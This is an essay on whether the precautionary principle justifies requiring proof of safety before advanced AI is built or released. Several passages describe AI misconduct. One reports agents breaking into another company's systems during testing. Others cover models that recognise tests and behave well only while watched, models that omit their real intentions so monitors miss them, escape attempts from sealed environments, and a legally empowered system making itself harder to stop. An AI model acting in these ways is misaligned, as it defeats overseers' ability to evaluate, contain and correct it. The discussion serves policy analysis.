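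Nobody has said how to measure either condition, or specified which scientists count towards the consensus and how many may dissent. Public buy-in isn't evidence of safety, because a system that every expert thought safe would remain illegal if voters didn't want it. One can defend requiring buy-in by arguing that people should consent to risks they will bear, as patients do before an operation, but the precautionary principle alone doesn't justify it. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo.

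Congress has since received a bill that goes further, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Only another law could lift the ban, whatever evidence of safety a developer offered. For other advanced systems, the bill would pause development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval before deployment. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

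Published accounts of the bill differ on where to draw the line between systems that are permanently banned and those that need approval. In Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A system that only equalled a good lawyer, programmer and accountant could be permanently banned under the first definition, but would probably need only approval under the second.

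In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, without waiting until 2027. Sanders called for the same pause and ban, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. If leading scientists are worried, he asked, according to Common Dreams, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" This is the strong version of the precautionary principle without its limits, since expert concern is enough to justify action, whatever has to be given up. The bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump can veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

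### Whether international law already requires action

Legislators may have less freedom here than they suppose, if the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden are right that states already have a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues build the argument in five steps:

1. States wrote precaution into treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the seas and biodiversity, and later into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. It has therefore become a general principle that reaches beyond the environment.
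2. AI meets the principle's threshold, because many experts fear irreversible harm and scientists disagree about how likely it is.
3. The principle obliges states to act and doesn't merely excuse them if they do. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to states' duty of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life, which binds every state, includes a duty to guard against foreseeable threats. The UN Human Rights Committee does not require a threat to be imminent, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.
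5. Human rights law places no direct duties on companies, so states must control them through licensing and supervision. They must do so even if the people at risk live abroad.

The strongest objections are to step 1, and the article's notes include some of them. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal body found that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had recognised it as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment.

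Step 4 could partly rescue the argument, because human rights bodies have applied precaution without waiting for that dispute to be settled. But the Human Rights Committee endorsed the precautionary approach for climate change and environmental damage, and a reservoir is a far more familiar hazard than a machine that escapes control. A court would have to extend these precedents a long way to cover extinction by AI.

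Even if every step of the argument holds, the duty is to regulate, and a state could fulfil it without making developers prove safety. The article favours shifting the burden of proof to developers because they have the information, but concedes that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach may help in interpreting a treaty, but that this does not mean the burden of proof reverses. Requiring proof of safety before building will therefore take new legislation.

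### Approval before release, as for medicines

The usual model for such legislation is drug approval. The podcast host Shapira held a debate about it in late 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI. A drug company runs clinical trials to measure how often each side effect occurs and how much patients benefit. Experts with no financial stake then decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Under Tegmark's proposal, an AI company would have to persuade such experts that its system won't teach terrorists to make bioweapons or escape human control.

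Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but he wrongly put the number of American babies harmed at more than 100,000. The drug injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug. The true story supports his case better, because Kelsey didn't know that the drug deformed babies and didn't have to prove it. Gaps in the company's evidence were enough. At the time, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object within a set period. Congress ended that in 1962, and companies have had to wait for approval since then.

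Drug approval sets a lower standard than the 2023 letter did. The FDA approves chemotherapy, which is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. An AI regulator that copied this standard would have to weigh a system's benefits against its dangers, and could approve one that still carried some risk of disaster.

Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that the model transfers. He pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the turbine blades meet a certain chemical standard, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash. Nobody has worked out the corresponding statements for a system that can do almost anything. He also thinks approval rules lock in the assumptions of the people who write them. The FDA's trials measure average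 effects over large groups, which doesn't suit cancers that differ from one patient to the next and need personalised treatments.

Ball's political objection is harder to answer. He expects that once a regulator can refuse a system, everyone who stands to lose from AI will press for more grounds for refusal, beginning with job losses. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said in reply to a similar idea that he wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry much about the results either. They are fairly close on a narrow test but disagree sharply about whether it would stay narrow. A statute could help by limiting refusals to a fixed list of harms, though a later Congress could lengthen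 the list.

Ball also reversed the burden of proof, arguing that every system of advance approval has serious drawbacks, so those who propose one must first show that it is worth having. How strong their case must be depends on the danger, and the debaters' estimates of that were far apart. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over and kill people on a vast scale at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI has nothing like the FDA. Ball mainly prefers lawsuits and controls at physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but he accepted that lawsuits can't deal with the largest harms. He suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. This is a good reply, because Ball's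 argument covers only dangers that a company notices.

Ball's best argument against the October statement is that researchers can't find out whether a system is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under restraint. A prohibition on development would therefore also stop much of the work that might satisfy its first condition. If the law exempted a few approved researchers, they would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considers dangerous in itself.

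Drug regulators solved a similar problem by approving trials in stages, starting with a few volunteers. That works because an early trial can hurt only the people in it. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent that.

### Safety cases and a check before training

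Engineers in other dangerous industries use a document called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a list of test results, it has to state why the results support the conclusion. A simple case for an AI model might run as follows:

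- **Claim:** releasing this model will not noticeably help an amateur to make a pathogen.
- **Argument:** the model can't guide anyone through the hardest laboratory steps.
- **Evidence:** amateurs who used it in a trial did no better than amateurs with a search engine.
- **Assumption:** the trial drew out everything the model can do.

A reviewer can challenge any line of a safety case, and here would probably start with the assumption. A safety case also states the standard a system must meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, though someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

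OpenAI has moved some way towards this. On 9 September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

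Then, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the check to an earlier stage. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a system for succeeding at tasks. Such a rule would cover dangers that arise during training and testing. However, OpenAI does not propose requiring full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

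By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases and a safety review at each stage from training to public release, and reports that the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's standards. OpenAI produces the evidence and loses time when the evidence falls short, as supporters of shifting the burden of proof want. But it also sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, overseen by a committee of its own foundation's board. Drug companies, however careful, need approval from an outside regulator.

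### Proving a negative with unreliable tests

Ball told Tegmark that nobody can prove a negative, and he is right if proof means certainty. But regulators ask only for good evidence that failures are rarer than some limit, and a long run without failures can provide it. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, a regulator can rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million trials, which is expensive but still a finite amount of work.

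The calculation depends on the trials resembling real use, and that is where AI differs from a turbine blade. A blade can't tell a test rig from an aircraft. A capable AI system may recognise a test and behave well for as long as it lasts. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous and that harmless systems always pass:

| Chance that the tests expose a dangerous system | Chance that a system which passed is dangerous |
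|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the regulator learns nothing from a pass. Repeating the tests doesn't help, since a system that recognised the first test will probably recognise the tenth. The objection about proving a negative fails in general, but a narrower objection holds. No number of passed tests can show that a system is safe unless somebody knows how often the tests miss a dangerous one.

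Developers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on good behaviour. OpenAI measures how reliably its monitors catch misconduct when they read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company wants the first safety check that laboratories share to test how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't set the threshold or defined what would count as passing. This kind of monitoring can miss misconduct because a model may leave its real intention out of what it writes.

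Developers can also make a safety case by arguing that a system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. OpenAI depends heavily on this argument during training because it says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. Their failure to escape is evidence that the environment can contain models no more capable than they are, but the next model may be better at escaping. The argument also weakens on release, since customers want systems that can use the internet, run programs and handle money.

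A rule that requires proof before building would thus work differently at different stages. A developer might be able to show that a model is safe to train inside a sealed laboratory but not yet that it is safe to connect to the internet, so a regulator could approve the training and refuse the connection. For the most capable systems, the refusal could last for years, until researchers learn how often their tests miss a dangerous system, and people would go without any benefits of those systems in the meantime.

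## The objection that precaution forbids every option

Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a plausible threat of serious harm is always a reason to stop. But a regulator who refuses to approve an AI system also risks serious harm, because the system might have prevented a disaster. If approving the system threatens serious harm too, the principle counts against both options, even though the regulator has to choose one.

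Sunstein made this objection famous by arguing that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid regulation as well as innovation. Suppose a tanker has spilled oil off a coast, and biologists propose releasing microbes that digest it. The oil could ruin the fishery if they do nothing, but the microbes could spread and do damage too. A rule against plausible threats of serious harm forbids both leaving the oil and treating it with microbes. Similarly, a country that closes its nuclear plants to prevent an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

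Most people who apply the principle don't feel paralysed. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice some risks and overlook others. After a reactor accident, people think about radiation and forget coal smoke, so the principle seems to favour closing nuclear plants. Someone who worried mainly about coal smoke could use the same principle to keep them open. If Sunstein is right, people decide the matter when they choose which danger to look at, before they apply the principle.

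The weak version escapes this objection because it only rules out a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay, but critics call it trivial. Steel calls the combined charge that the principle is either trivial or self-defeating the "dilemma objection". Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see the Rio wording as more than a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before cost-effective measures. But a truism can be worth writing into law if officials ignore it, as the long delays over asbestos suggest they sometimes do.

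### Manson and Pascal's wager

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the precautionary principle that requires a remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. He called it the catastrophe principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his objection using Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. If the bare possibility of eternal suffering is enough to require belief, it is also enough to forbid belief.

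Manson argued that the catastrophe principle fails in the same way, because any remedy might also end in catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without the means to stop a plague, or push the work into a secret laboratory with no safety staff. Nobody can rule out these outcomes, so the principle both requires and forbids the ban. An exception for remedies that could themselves be catastrophic doesn't help, because every remedy could be, and the principle would then never apply.

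The natural reply is to count only dangers with a plausible mechanism, much as Gardiner counts only realistic threats. Loss of control over AI probably meets this standard, but most of the disasters one could imagine a ban causing would not. This answers Manson's objection, which, as Turner and Hartzell note, is aimed at the weakest possible standard of evidence. But they also warn that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

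Ahteensuu (2007) concluded that the charge of incoherence defeats only implausible versions of the principle. He is right about the version Manson attacks, but Steel points out that requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help when both the original danger and the danger from the remedy meet that standard.

### A disaster that only AI could have prevented

The earlier example of a government deciding whether to allow a technology had two possible states of the world, and restriction was safe in both. Suppose there is a third, in which a pandemic breaks out and only advanced AI could design a vaccine in time.

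| | AI is safe | AI is catastrophic | Only AI could prevent a disaster | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −10,000 | +100 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | +20 | +20 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

Maximin now cannot rank the two options, because their worst outcomes are equal. The usual tie-break is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are +100 for allowing the technology and +20 for restricting it, so even this very cautious rule now favours allowing it. Minimax regret also favours allowing it, by a small margin, because allowing can fall short of the best available outcome by at most 10,020 and restricting by at most 10,100.

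Neither result deserves much trust. Maximin would favour restriction again if the pandemic were slightly less terrible than the AI catastrophe, at −9,999, but would favour allowing if it were at −10,001. Nobody can compare two possible ends of civilisation that precisely, and it would be strange for the decision to depend on a single point.

The choice should depend on how likely each disaster is. Let c be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and s the chance of a disaster that only AI could prevent. The expected value of allowing the technology is 100 − 10,100c, and that of restricting it is 20 − 10,020s. Restriction is better when c is greater than s by about 0.8 percentage points. If both are 2%, the government should allow the technology. If c is 3% and s is 1%, it should restrict it. But maximin appealed to people because it seemed to let them decide without knowing these probabilities.

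Gardiner's narrower principle doesn't contradict itself here, because it applies only when restriction guarantees an acceptable minimum, and in the third state restriction doesn't. Steel thinks the principle avoids contradiction only by becoming much less useful. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, people hardly need a principle to justify taking it. That is somewhat unfair to Gardiner, since people do sometimes refuse such precautions, but his principle does give no guidance in many of the hardest cases.

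### Steel's consistency test

Some defenders have tried to keep the remedy's own dangers out of the decision. Per Sandin suggested that each use of the principle has a context in which one danger is salient. In his example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm, and that resistance bears on how doctors should prescribe. Ignoring it would confirm Sunstein's diagnosis. Other defenders argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government acts when it passes a regulation, so this argument would give the harms of regulation more weight, the opposite of what its defenders want.

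Steel himself answers the objection with his consistency requirement. Suppose officials use the version "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause a catastrophe, ban it", and they have some evidence that advanced AI could escape control. They must apply the same rule to the ban. If nobody has evidence that the ban would lead to catastrophe, the ban passes. If there is comparable evidence for a pandemic that only AI could stop, the ban fails, and they need a different remedy or a different version of the principle.

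There is often a third option with a better worst case. Suppose the government restricts AI but lets a sealed laboratory use it for vaccine research, and this reduces the loss in the third state from 10,000 to 500. The worst outcome of this policy is −500, so it ranks above both original options even under maximin. Many supposed paradoxes of precaution depend on considering only a total ban and complete freedom.

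A weakness of the test is that officials can adjust the standard of evidence. If the evidence for an AI catastrophe is moderate and the evidence for the pandemic is weak, a standard set between them permits the ban. A lower standard rules the ban out, and a higher one never triggers it. In effect, the test favours guarding against whichever danger has the better evidence. That is sensible, but it requires comparing two dangers, which many people hoped they could avoid by using the principle. When the evidence is equally good on both sides and no intermediate remedy exists, no version of the principle passes the test. Steel accepts that the principle then cannot justify the action, and mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

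So Sunstein's objection succeeds against any version of the precautionary principle that covers only the danger of the activity. For versions that also apply to the remedy, it shows only that they sometimes give no answer.

### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson's criticism would apply even if every remedy were harmless. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he argued that plausible versions of the principle conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. One of his results concerns the rule discussed earlier, which ranks options only by their chance of catastrophe. His stronger result uses a milder rule and shows that nobody can combine it with three other conditions:

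- **Precaution:** if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, prefer the other, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** some increase in the chance of catastrophe can be exactly balanced by better prospects of ordinary benefits. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world, don't prefer the other.
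- **Ordering:** any two options can be compared, and preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Stefánsson later found a stronger proof that doesn't need dominance and requires only that benefits can at least balance the added danger. It works with judgments of what is more or less likely, but numbers make it easier to follow. Let "sufficiently more likely" mean at least one percentage point more likely, and consider three AI policies:

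| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Benefits otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | Modest |
| B | 2.6% | Large |
| C | 3.2% | Very large |

1. B is only 0.6 points more dangerous than A, so the precaution rule doesn't apply. If B's benefits are large enough, the trade-off condition makes B at least as good as A.
2. C is only 0.6 points more dangerous than B, so in the same way C can be at least as good as B.
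3. By transitivity, C is at least as good as A.
4. But C is 1.2 points more dangerous than A, so the precaution rule says to prefer A to C.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. A government that accepted steps 1, 2 and 4 but gave up transitivity would be willing to replace A with B, then B with C, and then pay to get A back.

A defender could replace the required difference with a fixed ceiling, so that the rule rejects any policy whose chance of catastrophe is above, for example, 1%. This removes the cycle but creates another problem. Suppose farmers want to use two chemicals that don't interact, each with a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule would allow either one alone but reject both together, because their combined chance is about 1.2%. Stefánsson compares this with choosing where to live. Someone who would rather be in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer Boston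 for the whole year, but a regulator with a ceiling can favour each approval and oppose the combination. To be safe, the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit, all at once.

Vredenburgh found this difficulty with successive AI releases. It seems less serious than a cycle, since a regulator can cap the total and give each applicant a share, as governments do with pollution. But early applicants might use up the total before somebody submits a far more valuable product.

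### Boyer-Kassem's reply

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his premises. He argues that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, while the principle matters most when that list is incomplete. For example, the people who approved CFCs did not foresee damage to the ozone layer. Stewart replies that the list can be provisional and vague, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use when people can't specify any outcomes. Stefánsson concedes that his own results don't cover this kind of ignorance, but adds that nobody has yet produced a precise and plausible rule that does. Boyer-Kassem has therefore identified a limit to the theorem without providing a principle that works beyond it.

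He also objects that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team can use either of two methods to repair a leaking nuclear plant. With invented numbers, method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% probability, and method X kills them in five other situations, each with a 6% probability. Under Peterson's rule, the team should use X because 6% is less than 10%. No sensible advocate of precaution would choose X, since it is three times as likely to kill the team.

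This is a good objection to Peterson's wording, but it doesn't remove the problem with the principle. Stefánsson says the rule should apply only in cases where each option has one possible catastrophe. Any general principle of precaution should still imply this rule in those simple cases, and they are enough to produce the contradiction.

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to Peterson's trade-off condition, under which benefits can make up for some increase in the chance of a very bad outcome. People who support precaution think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, so they will reject the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the precautionary principle is irrational.

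Stewart's version of the argument assumes only that there is at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic, where it is acceptable to choose the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. The precaution rule says that this choice is never acceptable, so it contradicts the assumption. A defender of the rule therefore has to deny that any such pair exists. Denying that people can compare every pair of options, or that their preferences are transitive, isn't enough, because the argument doesn't rely on either claim.

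The proof is short because its premise contradicts the rule, but defenders still have to choose how to respond. They can say that no benefit ever justifies a sufficiently large increase in the chance of catastrophe, which is consistent but very strict. Most defenders don't want to go that far. Stefánsson points out that people who know about the possible existential risks of AI research happily support it for the sake of fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Alternatively, defenders can let the meaning of "sufficiently" depend on the benefits, so that a larger gain justifies a larger increase in danger. This also avoids the contradiction, but it requires weighing benefits against dangers every time.

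Peterson's criticism therefore still applies to a version of the principle that combines a fixed margin of danger with ordinary trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem claims only that Peterson has not proved the principle incoherent, and says that his own work does not show it to be coherent. Peterson still accepts the principle as a rule about evidence that favours reversing the burden of proof, so his theorem is not an argument against asking developers for proof of safety.

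### Cautious rules that still give an answer

A government can be cautious without using any of the rules that fail. Stewart describes a two-stage rule that starts from a range of probability estimates. The government first keeps only the options that are best on at least one estimate in the range. It then picks the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

In the example with three states, suppose experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe between 0.5% and 5%, and the chance of a disaster that only AI could prevent between 0.1% and 1%. Allowing AI is best on some of these estimates and restricting it is best on others, so both options pass the first stage. The lowest expected value is −405 for allowing and about −80 for restricting, so the government restricts AI. If the chance of the preventable disaster could be as high as 5%, the lowest expected value of restricting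 would be −481, and the government would allow AI. The rule gives an answer in both cases, although people can still argue about the ranges. Stewart notes that Paul Bartha and colleagues prefer the reverse order, which puts avoiding catastrophe first and then maximises expected value.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives extra weight to worse outcomes, an approach that helped earlier with safety rules that leave some danger in place. In one of its examples, a cautious person weights the best outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to worse outcomes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1.5% if the government allows the technology and 1% if it restricts it. Expected value favours allowing it, at about −52 against −80 for restricting it. Buchak's weights raise the chance of catastrophe to about 3% for allowing and 2% for restricting, and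 so favour restricting, at about −179 against −201 for allowing.

This rule still works when every option could end in disaster. Buchak supports using it in public policy because governments choose for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, including people not yet born. She thinks governments should therefore assume these people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Critics can dispute how cautious that is, but they can't object that the rule forbids every option.

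### Protecting AI systems and protecting people from them

Precautions can also conflict because people disagree about whom to protect. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has defended precautions for animals whose capacity for pain is uncertain, and has extended the approach to AI. On this view, if an AI system might suffer, people should take reasonable steps to protect it without waiting for proof. But people who fear losing control of AI want to confine these systems, test them hard and keep the power to switch them off.

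Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, uses the uncertainty about consciousness to argue for limited legal personhood. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued although it has no feelings, and Brensing thinks an advanced AI system could act through a company in the same way. A human-controlled holding company would keep formal liability, a veto and the authority to shut the system down.

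Brensing's main argument is that wrongly denying a system moral importance is much worse than wrongly granting it. Wrongly granting it wastes resources and creates legal rights that are hard to withdraw, while treating a system that can suffer as an object may do severe and irreversible harm to a conscious being. He adds that excluding capable systems could also make them hostile, with consequences as severe as human extinction.

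The comparison leaves out the risk of catastrophe from giving an AI system legal powers. A system with unintended aims could use money and contracts to hire people, rent computers and make itself harder to stop. Someone who fears losing control would therefore include extinction among the risks. Sunstein described this pattern, in which a precaution looks obvious until somebody lists its own dangers. The human veto reduces the danger here, but only as long as the person holding it can understand what the company is doing.

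Some people who don't expect machines to take over also object. The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies run by algorithms could help people evade responsibility and break the law. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that legal personhood would let businesses shift liability onto machines. Brensing answers that his holding company stays liable and that courts can look behind a company set up to escape its obligations.

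His remedy is also poorly suited to the concern about suffering. He says the proposal deals only with legal agency and makes no claim about sentience or moral status. Owning a bank account wouldn't keep a system that can suffer from suffering, or keep its human owner from switching it off. The possibility of sentience supports some kind of protection, but it doesn't specifically support letting a system own property and make contracts.

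Steel's test helps find better remedies. A developer could store a retired system's parameters instead of deleting them, or avoid training methods that might cause distress. Neither gives the system money or legal power, so the fear of losing control doesn't rule them out. Declining to build systems that show serious signs of sentience would meet both concerns, but people would lose any benefits from those systems.

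Other conflicts have no such solution. Turner and Hartzell found a similar problem in the Wingspread statement, which calls for protecting both human health and the environment but gives no guidance for when a genetically modified crop would relieve hunger but damage wildlife. They suggest that people may have to rank the two aims. Ranking could also be necessary with OpenAI's escape tests. If a model could suffer, repeated tests might hurt it, but without them nobody would know whether the isolated environment can hold it. A regulator would have to weigh the chance that the model feels anything against the chance that it escapes, and can currently only guess at both.

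## The case for a presumption in favour of innovation

When there is too little evidence to tell whether a technology is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Supporters of precaution usually place it on the developer. People in an opposing tradition place it on whoever wants a restriction, so a new technology goes ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous enough to stop. They accept that technology does harm, but they think that nobody can foresee most of an invention's benefits, that people can correct most harms as they appear, and that restrictions harm people whom nobody notices.

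### The proactionary principle

The best-known statement of this view came from transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The philosopher Max More was president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), he defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians wanted to increase it. At a summit in 2004, the institute criticised the precautionary principle and looked for a replacement. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. More then wrote the replacement, drawing on their discussions.

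More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, begins with the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, and infers that the burden of proof belongs to those who propose restrictions. They have to meet several demands:

- The harm must be both severe and significantly probable.
- They must count the benefits that people would lose, and the risks of whatever people would use instead.
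- They must judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones, such as infection and famine.
- They must rely on the available science, and not on popular perception.
- The restriction must be in proportion to the probable effects.

Most of this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The difference appears when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier solvent example, one rat study found kidney damage and two did not. Nobody has shown that harm is significantly probable, so the company may sell the solvent, and customers who fall ill can sue. This is the common-law approach that More prefers, in which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone before the trial, except that there is no court and nobody is held responsible for the harm the order causes.

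A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* adds a trigger requiring officials to revisit each decision once conditions may have changed. This is sensible whichever side bears the burden of proof, because permissions and bans can both become outdated.

More's criteria are hard to apply to loss of control over AI. He tells officials to put immediate threats before distant ones and likely threats before unlikely ones, but also irreversible harm before temporary harm. Extinction is irreversible, but nobody can say how likely or distant it is, so the criteria conflict. He also requires those who want a restriction to show a significant probability of harm. If nobody can estimate that probability reliably, they can never meet this requirement, just as developers can never prove perfect safety.

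### A state that backs risk-takers

More wanted to protect innovators from the state, whereas the sociologist Steve Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska want the state to help them. Their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) turns the principle into a political programme, with a proposed legal framework and a manifesto. According to David and Meredith's *Book Review Symposium*, Fuller and Lipinska claim that precaution shackles human potential and that citizens have a "right" to liberate science. They also claim that a government which avoids risk harms its people by denying them opportunities they never learn about. One chapter aims to recover "the science of eugenics", which will alarm readers who remember what states did under that name.

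Fuller describes the principle as the view that humanity does better by embracing risk as an opportunity than by fearing it. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he predicts that the dispute will replace the division between left and right. His politics are closer to the left than More's. *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (Fuller, 2014), written for a centre-left handbook, traces the welfare state's poor image to Rawls, whose argument for maximin Gardiner adapted. Fuller's proposed welfare state would encourage people to take risks and would support those who lose.

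That support would answer a common complaint about letting innovators go first. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, use fossil fuels to show that how much knowledge people want before acting tends to depend on what they could gain or lose. The companies gain from higher production and don't bear the full burden of contamination, while people who might lose their clean water would like more certainty first. If the state promised these neighbours compensation, they would have less reason to object, at least to harms that money can repair.

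### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies a similar presumption to AI. He calls it permissionless innovation and defines it as "a general freedom to research and develop new algorithmic capabilities". In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he contrasts it with a proposal to treat AI systems as unlawful until their developers show that they are harmless. He thinks such a rule would greatly limit innovation and leave people with fewer products, higher prices and fewer jobs.

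Thierer also argues that people learn how to make a technology safe mainly through trial and error. A company that must wait for permission makes fewer attempts and learns more slowly. He cites historians who blame regulation for cutting this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He allows exceptions, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. For most other dangers he prefers professional standards, informal international norms and constant communication between governments and developers. He rejects a global regulator, and considers bans and pauses futile because many countries would never agree to them.

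X-rays show what is right and wrong in the argument from unforeseen uses. Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharge tubes, and doctors were soon using them to look for broken bones. No committee could have weighed that benefit before he began. X-rays appear, with electricity and chlorinated water, on More's list of things people would lack if their ancestors had followed the precautionary principle. But reports of radiation injuries began in 1896, and lead screens and shorter exposures would have spared many people with little loss to medicine. More's list contains only inventions that turned out well, just as the European Environment Agency's contains only hazards that proved real.

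The argument about unseen victims is stronger. A patient injured by a new drug can hire a lawyer and talk to reporters, but a patient who dies because the drug arrived three years late may never have heard of it. Econlib (2007) explains this through opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they choose one thing over another. Progress prevented by a government ban is as much a loss as the damage done by progress the government allowed.

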